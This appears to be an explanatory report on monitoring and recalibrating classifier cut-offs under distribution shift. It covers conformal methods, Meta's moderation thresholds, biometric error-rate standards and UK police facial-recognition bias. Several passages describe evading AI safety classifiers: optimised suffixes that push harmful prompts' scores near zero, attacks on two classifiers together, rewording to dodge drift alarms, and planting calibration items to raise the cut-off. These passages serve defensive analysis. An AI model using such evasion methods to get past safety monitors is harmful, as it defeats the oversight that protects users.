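Machine labels can speed up risk tracking a little. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined risk tracking with prediction-powered inference, using one human label and 15 unlabelled items at each step. When they gradually added noise to images, the risk passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for human labels alone. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for human labels alone.

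A method that used no human labels raised no alarm in the image test. Zhang and colleagues add that such methods depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about the model's calibration.

### What an alarm can reveal about its cause

Risk tracking can show that errors have increased but not why. Prinster and colleagues try to identify the cause by running two betting tests side by side. One uses only the inputs to detect whether they have changed. The main test also uses the correct labels and measures how unusual each prediction error is compared with errors on earlier items.

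When the inputs change, the system adjusts the main test by giving more weight to earlier items that resemble the new ones. If the weights are accurate and similar items still have the same correct labels, the bets remain fair and the main test should not raise an alarm. The two results together suggest a diagnosis:

| Input test | Main test | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The inputs changed, but reweighting was enough to adjust for it |
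| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

Prinster and colleagues compared the main test with the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three data sets: medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, the main test took 116 to 190 items on average to detect concept drift, and the sequential test took 537 to 803. When both methods instead controlled the average time between false alarms, the gap was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. The main test is faster partly because it responds to any unexplained change in the errors, while the sequential test responds only to evidence that the error rate has risen.

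In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that betting tests of this kind, when run without reweighting, often missed gradual changes and could not distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. The tests also missed a change present from the start, because they had no earlier normal traffic to compare it with.

Prinster and colleagues' system needs a correct label for every item in the main test and enough data to estimate the weights. When Leong tested a similar reweighting, the weights were uninformative for three of the four safety classifiers. The theory also requires that, when nothing is wrong, each new item does not depend on the order of earlier ones. Messages in one conversation are unlikely to meet this condition, so an operator would do better to sample from separate conversations.

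Adaptive attackers could also cause a misdiagnosis. If they reword only the harmful 0.1% of items, the inputs as a whole barely change, so the input test will probably raise no alarm. If the labelled sample contains enough of their items to trigger the main test, the result looks like concept drift, even though the definition of harm has not changed. The operator would have to read the missed items to discover the rewording.

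## Resetting the cut-off, and what resetting can go wrong

An operator who knows that a cut-off no longer performs as intended can respond in five main ways. Each restores some of the cut-off's guarantees but sacrifices others.

| Response | What it can restore | What it gives up or leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a new cut-off from recent harmless traffic | False-positive budget | Recall may fall |
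| Reweight the old calibration data | False-positive budget, if only the mix of items has changed | Fewer calibration items effectively count |
| Update the cut-off after every label | Long-run average of one error rate | Control over any particular day |
| Retrain the classifier | Recall at the same false-positive rate | The old cut-off and comparisons with earlier results |
| Send uncertain items to a second classifier or a person | Precision, and recall close to the cut-off | Time and money, and recall on items with low scores |

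If 5% of harmless items in the running example start to score one point higher, the false-positive rate rises to 0.19%. Recalibrating on fresh harmless traffic moves the cut-off from 3.09 to 3.30, which brings the rate back to 0.1% but lowers recall from 90% to 86%. If attackers have lowered the scores of harmful items instead, recalibration does not move the cut-off, because the harmless scores have not changed.

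Retraining can improve the ranking itself, but it needs labelled examples of the new attacks. It also changes the scores, so the developer has to choose a new cut-off or ship a fixed scale with each release.

A second opinion helps most with items near the cut-off. In the running example, about 21,800 unflagged items a day score between 2 and 3.09, and 91 of them are harmful. Reading them all would take people about 1,800 hours a day, so most operators would need a second classifier.

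Leong tested second classifiers on 49 harmful prompts whose optimised suffixes had made a DeBERTa classifier score them as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37. But the suffixes often push DeBERTa's scores close to zero. In a sample that Leong checked by hand, the scores of 20 out of 22 prompts fell from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01. A rule that forwards only middling scores would miss such prompts, so the second classifier would have to check all traffic. GPT-4o mini flagged 84% of 49 attack prompts but also 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones, which in the running example would mean about 7,000 harmless items flagged a day. An attacker with full access to both classifiers can also target them together. Leong's simulated attacker brought both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

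A second classifier can also fail silently. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens of output, none gave a valid score in 100 attempts, because hidden reasoning used up the tokens. If the software reads an empty reply as a harmless score, every forwarded item passes.

### Reweighting old calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to reuse old calibration data when the mix of items has changed. Each item x gets a weight called the density ratio:

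w(x) = frequency of items like x in new traffic / frequency of items like x in old traffic

For a false-positive budget α, the operator uses the lowest calibration score τ that satisfies:

Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration items above τ + w(x) ≤ α × [Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration items + w(x)]

where x is the new item. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 harmless calibration items contain computer code, and that code then grows from 2% to 20% of harmless traffic. Each code item gets a weight of 10 and every other item a weight of about 0.82. The weights add up to 10,000, so a budget of 0.1% allows a total weight of about 10 above the cut-off, including the weight of the message being classified. If that message is ordinary, up to eleven ordinary calibration items can lie above the cut-off, but no code items can. If it contains code, its own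 weight uses almost the whole budget, so the cut-off is the highest calibration score.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, this is about 3,800 items instead of 10,000. A few large weights can also weaken formal guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a case where the ratio is about 21 for one rare group and 0.99 for everything else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

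Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They measured coverage, the share of cases in which the set of predicted answers includes the correct one. For a cut-off calibrated on harmless items, this corresponds to the share of harmless items that the system does not flag. The target was 90%. When they changed the mix of test cases, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage with the weights varied more from trial to trial than coverage had without a shift.

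Estimating the weights takes a large sample of unlabelled new traffic. The method also requires that an item's correct label has not changed and that every kind of new item also occurred in the old traffic, so weighting can't correct for a language that is missing from the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version for label shift, but a cut-off calibrated only on harmless items doesn't need it, because label shift leaves its false-positive rate unchanged.

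### When the weights collapse

Leong tried reweighting on the four safety classifiers from the drift-detection trial. After an alarm, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish the embeddings of old texts from those of new ones, and used its odds, limited to between 0.1 and 10, as the density ratio. The system then built a set of plausible labels for each text and abstained unless the set contained exactly one label. The target was again 90% coverage. The table shows coverage on the new texts before and after reweighting, calculated from Leong's published differences.

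| Classifier | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, all the calibration texts received the same weight. An embedding contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred texts, the regression could separate old from new perfectly. It therefore classified every calibration text as quite unlike the new traffic and gave each one the minimum weight of 0.1, which had the same effect as not weighting them. The effective sample size was 300, the full calibration set. This would normally be a good sign, but here it only reflected the equal weights. Leong attributes at least part of the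 small remaining gains to the fixed weight given to the new item.

A control test on Text-Moderation confirmed that the regression could find differences where none existed. Leong randomly split texts from the same source in half and trained the regression to tell the halves apart. It classified 94% of its training texts correctly, but its AUROC on other texts was 0.53, close to guessing.

Leong then reduced each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. On public jailbreaks, Llama Guard's coverage rose by 33 percentage points, to 88.5%. ShieldGemma's rose to 89.5%, which is 20.5 points above its coverage without weights and 13 points above its coverage with the collapsed weights. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure the reduction's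 effect on paraphrases or suffixes.

These results show that the weights can recover from collapse, but they are weak evidence that reweighting restores a promised error rate. The calibration texts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the correct labels changed along with the texts, which the method does not allow for. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, and a system can reach high coverage by abstaining often. At 32 numbers, the effective sample size was about 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma. These sizes may be enough for a 10% error rate, but split conformal prediction needs at least 999 items for a 0.1% error rate.

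### Updating after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid density ratios by correcting the cut-off after each labelled item. For a false-positive budget α, the operator keeps a working budget αₜ and sets the cut-off at the (1 − αₜ) quantile of recent harmless scores. After each harmless item, the working budget changes to:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

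where errₜ is 1 if the system flagged the item and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A false alarm lowers the working budget, which raises the cut-off. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and a 10% error target in their main example. Starting from 10%, an unflagged item raises the working budget to 10.05%, a false alarm then lowers it to 9.60%, and another unflagged item raises it to 9.65%.

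The method comes with a guarantee for any sequence of data, even one that an attacker chooses. If the working budget falls below zero, the system flags nothing, so there are no more false alarms and the budget starts to rise. Similarly, it falls again once it exceeds 1. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the errors can add up in one direction. After T items:

|average error − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

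Gibbs and Candès applied the method to forecasts of share-price volatility. They examined 12 stocks and show results for four, which they chose because a fixed setting clearly failed on them. The adaptive method stayed near its target on all 12.

The guarantee is much weaker at the error rates that safety classifiers need. With a budget of 0.1%, a step size of 0.005 and 100,000 labelled harmless items, the bound on the gap between the average false-positive rate and the budget is 1.004 / 500, or about 0.2%. The average rate could therefore be 0.3%, three times the budget, and still satisfy the guarantee. Labelling that many items at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. The bound has to allow for a very bad starting point, but Gibbs and Candès show that the expected gap can be far smaller if the initial setting is nearly right.

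The steps themselves cause more trouble. With a 0.1% budget, an unflagged item raises the working budget from 0.1% to 0.1005%, but a false alarm lowers it to about −0.4%. The system then flags nothing, harmful or harmless, until it has received another 799 labelled harmless items. The next table shows what different step sizes would do in the running example if harmless traffic stayed the same.

| Step size | Working budget after a false alarm at 0.1% | Share of the time the system flags nothing | Labelled harmless items for a bound of 0.01% |
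|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −4.9% | about 80% | 210,000 |
| 0.005 | −0.4% | about 45% | 2 million |
| 0.00005 | 0.095% | almost none | 200 million |

With a step size of 0.005, the average false-positive rate would meet the budget in the long run, but average recall would drop to about half. A step small enough to keep the classifier running makes the guarantee almost useless. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the sensitivity to step size, but an operator with a 0.1% budget would probably do better to recalibrate in batches.

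Continuous updating also needs prompt and correct labels. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that, in a related method, a delay of up to D rounds multiplies the step-size terms in the guarantee by D. If the same applied here, a delay of 200 items would double the bound to 0.4%. Some labels may never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by choosing which predictions to keep tracking.

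Missing labels do less damage when the gaps follow a fixed schedule. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes a "lazy" teacher who labels only every tenth item, and reports that ordinary conformal predictors still stay valid in the long run. Real feedback rarely follows such a schedule, because the classifier's own decisions often determine which items people see.

### How feedback can be turned against the operator

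Attackers can raise a cut-off by sending harmless messages whose alarming wording makes them score high, such as questions about the plot of a thriller. With 10,000 calibration items and a 0.1% budget, the plain-quantile cut-off is the eleventh-highest score. If an attacker plants eleven harmless items that each score 5, the cut-off rises to 5 and recall drops from 90% to 26%. If the calibration items are sampled at random from a day's million messages, the attacker would have to send roughly 1,100 to get about eleven into the sample. Labelling the sample would not help, because the planted items are harmless.

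Lowering the cut-off is much harder for an attacker, who would have to supply half of the calibration set to double the false-positive rate by adding low-scoring items. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) treats enlarging and shrinking a prediction set as separate threats and also considers poisoned training data.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) describes how to make prediction sets conservative enough to withstand the worst change an attacker could make to a limited number of calibration items. An operator who expects at most eleven planted items could similarly ignore the eleven highest scores and use the 22nd-highest as the cut-off. If nobody attacks, this raises the average false-positive rate from 0.11% to 0.22%.

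The operator can also limit how many items each account contributes, though this underrepresents heavy users and does little against someone with many accounts. Limiting how far each reset can move the cut-off gives people time to notice an attack, but it also slows the response to real changes. Adaptive updating is especially vulnerable because, with a step size of 0.005, one false alarm can switch the classifier off for hundreds of labelled items, and the long-run guarantee would still hold because it limits only false alarms.

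If reviewers label only flagged items, their feedback can show that the cut-off is too low but never that it is too high. Suppose the operator raises it from 3.09 to 3.77 to save reviewers' time. Nobody reads the items between those scores, so the extra misses go unnoticed. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a similar problem in document search, where users can confirm the right document only if the system shows it to them. The method's average shortfall against the best possible predictor shrinks towards zero. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), earlier methods of this kind relied on independent data from one unchanging distribution, which attackers are unlikely to provide.

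The simplest defence is to label some unflagged items at random. In the running example, reading 1 in 100 of the unflagged items that score between 2 and 3.09 would take about 18 hours a day and find roughly one miss a day. At that rate, it would take 70 days to find the 64 misses needed to estimate the total number of misses to within 25%. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the system gets a label only when it declines to predict, so it gives up a prediction for every label.

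Self-training can entrench a classifier's errors, and a similar feedback loop can affect the cut-off alone. Suppose the operator treats all unflagged items as harmless and uses them to recalibrate to a 0.1% false-positive budget. All of those items score below the current cut-off, so the new cut-off is lower and flags another 0.1% of traffic. After ten such resets, the false-positive rate is about 1.1%, although neither the classifier nor the traffic has changed. To prevent this, people have to label items from both sides of the cut-off.

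### Who changes the cut-off, and when

An operator can review a cut-off on fixed dates or whenever an alarm goes off. With monthly reviews, a new problem lasts about 15 days on average before anyone looks for it. Alarms can be faster, but automatically resetting the cut-off after each one can lead to needless resets. These add noise because every calibration set of 10,000 items gives a somewhat different false-positive rate. Attackers may also learn to trigger resets. It is safer to investigate after an alarm, and to keep regular reviews to catch what the alarms miss.

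Restoring an agreed false-positive rate is a technical task that an engineer on duty can do. Choosing a different rate changes how the operator weighs false alarms against misses, so someone responsible for both should approve it. Any emergency change should revert to the old setting on a set date unless that person renews it.

Each version of a cut-off should be stored with the classifier release, the calibration sample and the labelling instructions behind it. The operator can then roll back all of them together, rather than apply an old cut-off to a new release, where it may flag far too much. Rollback works well against the operator's own mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, attributes a brief rise of more than 100% in false positives to a bug. Attackers, however, will still know what they learned before the rollback.

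Separate cut-offs for different languages or regions can equalise false-positive rates, as a separate cut-off for security researchers can. If harmless items in one language score one point higher than elsewhere, raising that language's cut-off from 3.09 to 4.09 keeps its false-positive rate at 0.1%. But if harmful items in that language do not also score higher, recall for that language falls to 61%, and attackers who notice can switch to using it. Each language also needs its own calibration set. Estimating a 0.1% rate to within 25% in each of 20 languages would take 1.28 million harmless items in total.

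### Meta's changes in both directions

Meta has both raised and lowered its cut-offs since 2023. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, confirms this but gives no figures. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the threshold for offensive content fell from 80% to 40%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta 'inappropriately removed' Hamas kidnapping videos, oversight board finds*, the change also covered hate speech, incitement and bullying.

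When hateful comments kept appearing, Meta tightened its filters again, but only in the Palestinian territories. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a journalist's summary of his Wall Street Journal story, describes objections from Muslim employees and reports that Meta's tools had struggled with the Palestinian Arabic dialect. If so, Meta applied its strictest setting in a region where its classifiers were prone to error.

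The Oversight Board's case shows that an appeal may give little protection. Meta's systems removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near a Gaza hospital, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers had given the video a high score for breaking the rules. Meta restored it with a warning screen only after the Board took up the case. The company had described the lower thresholds as temporary, but they were still in force on 11 December, two months after the 7 October attack.

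In January 2025, Meta announced that it would generally require higher confidence before removing posts. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer innocent posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirms that it raised its thresholds. Meta had estimated that 10% to 20% of removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It says it halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%.

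We can't attribute the whole drop in mistakes to the higher thresholds, because Meta also turned off some automated systems and added extra layers of review. The number of mistakes also tends to fall when a company removes less content, as Meta did in a range of policy areas. Precision accounts for the volume of removals, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

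None of these figures measures recall. The closest substitute is the prevalence of harmful content that remains on the platform, but Meta's explanations show that many things besides recall affect it. The table gives Meta's prevalence figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More violating content shared, and work to reduce mistakes |
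| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The rise in early 2025 fits Zuckerberg's warning that Meta would catch less, but Meta doesn't say how much of it came from the higher thresholds. The later change in reviewer training makes the 2025 figures hard to compare with one another. An operator can avoid that problem by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and new instructions.

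## Error-rate requirements in biometric standards and online-safety rules

Meta chose its own cut-offs, and within about fifteen months it lowered some of them and then announced it would raise them more generally. Regulators can influence such choices in two main ways. Biometric standards set an error rate that a product must meet. Online-safety rules let the company choose the rate but require it to follow a procedure for choosing and reviewing the rate, or to publish it.

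### How a similarity score becomes an error rate

A biometric system compares a new scan of a face, fingerprint or iris with a stored one and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score exceeds a cut-off, the system declares a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between scans of the same person that it rejects. A false match is a false positive, and the false non-match rate is one minus recall. A false match lets an impostor in at a login screen, or puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects in a police search.

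A vendor links a score to a false match rate by scoring many pairs of images of different people and finding the cut-off that only the permitted share of pairs exceeds. The US standards institute NIST describes measuring this rate on pairs of people of the same sex, age and ethnicity. Such people tend to look more alike than two people picked at random, so a cut-off that gives 1 false match in 10,000 on random pairs will usually give more on these pairs.

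The sample also has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the false-match rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. A group of 245 people provides 29,890 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one person whose face resembles many others can cause several false matches. A group of 60 people provides only 1,770 pairs, and even with no false matches, the tester could conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 590.

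The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a group that writes criteria for security testing, commented on a draft of the American rules and asked for a 1-in-10,000 limit "with adequate confidence level". The final clause does not specify a confidence level, but it requires testing under ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric performance tests.

### The American limits

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the rules for logging in to American government services. They distinguish what a system must do from what it should do.

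| Requirement | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate, in every demographic group | 1 in 10,000 or better | Mandatory |
| False non-match rate | Below 5% | Recommended |
| Presentation attacks accepted | Below 7% | Recommended |
| Consecutive failures before a delay of at least 30 seconds | 5, or 10 with attack detection | Mandatory |
| Consecutive failures before the system disables biometric login | 50, or 100 with attack detection | Mandatory |

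The guidelines set a much stricter limit for false matches than for false non-matches because a genuine user can usually try again. Limits on attempts matter because repeated attempts raise the chance of a false match. If 50 different people each tried once to get into someone's account, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.5%.

Revision 3 of the guidelines, published in 2017, allowed 1 false match in 1,000. The new limit is ten times stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the change reflects better technology and brings the limit closer to other standards, such as the FIDO Alliance's certification programme. Revision 3 also covered presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a photograph, mask or fake finger. According to Identity Week's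 *NIST updates biometric requirements in digital ID doc*, a draft set the minimum resistance to these attacks at 90%. Up to 10% of them could therefore succeed.

The revision that changed these figures took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments (NIST, 2025). NIST released the first draft of revision 4 in December 2022 and replaced it with a second in August 2024, according to the notice on its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2022). The final version appeared in July 2025 (NIST, 2025), when the old limit had been in place for eight years.

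Applying the limit to "all demographic groups" may matter more than making it ten times stricter. The guidelines also require a single fixed cut-off, on the grounds that changing it for each group isn't feasible, so the group with the highest false-match rate determines the cut-off for everyone.

Suppose that scores from comparing different people in group A are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A cut-off of 3.72 gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If the scores in group B average half a point higher, the same cut-off gives B a rate of about 1 in 1,600. Raising the cut-off to 4.22 brings B within the limit and lowers A's rate to about 1 in 82,000. But if genuine users' scores are also normal with the same spread, and 3% of these users in both groups failed at the old cut-off, about 8% will fail at the new one. The vendor would then meet the mandatory limit on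 false matches but miss the recommended limit on rejections of genuine users.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, makes evaluating performance across demographic groups optional in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024). The alliance revises its rules more often than NIST does. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) already required periodic review, and new editions followed in May 2024 and January 2025. The revision history in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) goes back to the 2017 drafts, one of which set the limit for false rejections at 3%.

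### A separate rate for attacks

The false match rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger and hope it passes for someone else's. It does not measure how often active attempts to fool the system succeed. NIST gives this as one reason for allowing a biometric only as part of multi-factor login, alongside a physical device.

Presentation attacks, such as masks and photographs, have their own test standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, and their own error rate, the share of impostors' attack attempts that the system accepts. A system that meets all the American limits could accept 1 in 10,000 ordinary strangers and almost 7% of the attacks in the test, a rate nearly 700 times as high.

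Averaging the two rates would hide this difference, much as average recall can hide poor recall on one attack family, and the result would depend on how many attacks the tester included. At these limits, the average false acceptance rate would be 0.08% if attacks made up 1% of the test and 0.7% if they made up 10%.

The guidelines do not set an error rate for every threat. They require attack detection for faces, recommend it for fingerprints and irises, and ban comparison by voice. They set no acceptance rate for injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds fake images directly into the software, and instead recommend checking that the sensor is genuine. This is probably sensible, because testers can build a collection of masks but have no settled collection of digital forgeries on which to measure a meaningful rate.

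### Why the certified rate is not the rate in use

A login compares one person with one stored record. A police search compares one face with every face in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the share of searches that return at least one wrong person would be:

false-positive rate of a search = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

where N is the number of faces in the database. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of 18,000 faces would return a wrong person 83% of the time. A cut-off good enough for unlocking a government account would therefore be useless for finding a suspect.

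In tests, Corsight's Apollo 4, a system that Essex Police use to scan faces in public places, had a higher false-positive rate with a larger watchlist. The rate was 0.002% with 1,800 faces on the watchlist and 0.017% with 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The share of listed people that the system recognised stayed the same.

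Conditions in the street affected recognition far more. At a cut-off of 55, Corsight's system recognised 86% to 94% of people in the laboratory test, depending on their demographic group, but 50.7% in a trial with paid actors in Essex. Essex Police had also said they would set the cut-off "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups fairly, but that figure came from tests of a different company's algorithm, whose scores use another scale.

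The fullest public measurements of differences between groups come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and in 3,914 it was not. The next table gives recall for the first set of searches and false-positive rates for the second.

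| Cut-off | Recall | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but the gap was 57 points. Someone who wanted to make the system look fairer could quote the ratio at 0.70 or the gap at 0.80.

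In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, used absolute rates to defend the algorithms in an earlier NIST study. It accepted that false match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times a baseline, but pointed out that almost all rates outside Somalia were below 1%. This is weak reassurance, because a rate just under 1% would still be almost 100 times the current American limit for logins, and searching a large database would multiply the errors.

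Raising the cut-off does not remove every difference between ethnic groups. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the algorithm found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. Raising the cut-off also changes who is disadvantaged, because a false positive affects a person in the database who had nothing to do with the crime, while a miss affects the victim and the investigation.

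The laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, so the verdict depends partly on the size of the test. At a cut-off of 0.85, the rates were 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women. The laboratory considered these rates too low for the difference to be significant, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. A larger test of the same algorithm at the same cut-off might have shown a significant difference.

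The error rate also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at the 0.70 cut-off for searches with the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested in England and Wales. With the same algorithm and cut-off, the share of searches that returned a wrong person fell from 34% to 13%, because most of these searches were for white men. Black women's share of the wrong first-choice candidates fell from 37% to 9%.

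Error rates in police work are probably higher than these. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and large, while police often search with stills from security and doorbell cameras. The real database also holds about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as the test database.

### A cut-off raised and lowered under pressure

The police database shows what can happen when nobody outside the police has set an error rate. The Home Office, the interior ministry, agreed contracts for independent testing in March 2024, according to *Biometrics*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2025). Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for which Wilding and Boffey obtained documents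 from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October, according to another ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

The council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a later inspection, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. Either way, the stricter setting probably lasted only weeks.

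The fall from 56% to 14% may reflect mostly the loss of wrong matches, since a potential match is not necessarily correct. If every match at the higher cut-off was correct, and that cut-off found 92% of the people who were in the database, as 0.90 did in the laboratory, then about 15 in 100 searches were for someone in the database. Going back to the old cut-off could then add at most about one correct match per 100 searches, along with about 41 searches that returned only wrong people.

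If poor images meant that the higher cut-off found only half of the people who were in the database, then 28 in every 100 searches were for someone in it. The old cut-off could then add up to 14 correct matches, along with at least 28 searches that returned only the wrong people. The police case for reversal is much stronger under this assumption. Deciding between the assumptions requires a count of how many lost leads were correct. Biometric Update reports that inspectors later found forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used the searches.

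The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published an updated version that December. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledges that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that, at the setting police use, over 99% of searches for someone in the database find the right person. If that figure comes from the same tests, the cut-off was probably about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, at least 2.7% of test searches for people outside the database returned a wrong person. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which setting was in use.

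The police had known about the bias for more than a year when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of it a few days before publication. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this late discovery disappointing, given the ICO's regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

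The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained user reviews each potential match, then an investigating officer reviews it again and seeks other evidence. These checks can remove many false positives, but their quality varies. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand the need to corroborate a match. It could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

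The old algorithm was still in use when the inspectorate reported in 2026. The Home Office and police chiefs were relying on extra training, oversight reports and equality assessments until they could replace it, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic differences. The inspectorate wants the new national system in place by December 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that police are still using the old algorithm "at biased settings".

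### Ofcom's duty to balance precision and recall

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets out a process for balancing precision and recall in its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, but no minimum for either. Services that compare image fingerprints to find known child abuse images should choose a suitable balance and review it periodically. In choosing it, they should consider how likely such images are to appear on the service, how many detections are wrong, and how well their own checks catch the wrong ones.

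A single precision requirement would be awkward for services where abuse images are not equally common. In a hypothetical example, two services use the same matching software, which finds 95% of known abuse images and wrongly matches one innocent image in a million. Known abuse images make up 1 in 10,000 uploads on the first service and 1 in a million on the second, so 99% of matches are correct on the first but only 49% on the second. A rule requiring 90% precision would make the second service tighten its cut-off and miss more abuse images, even though its software has the same error rates as the first service's and a reviewer would see only about two matches per million uploads.

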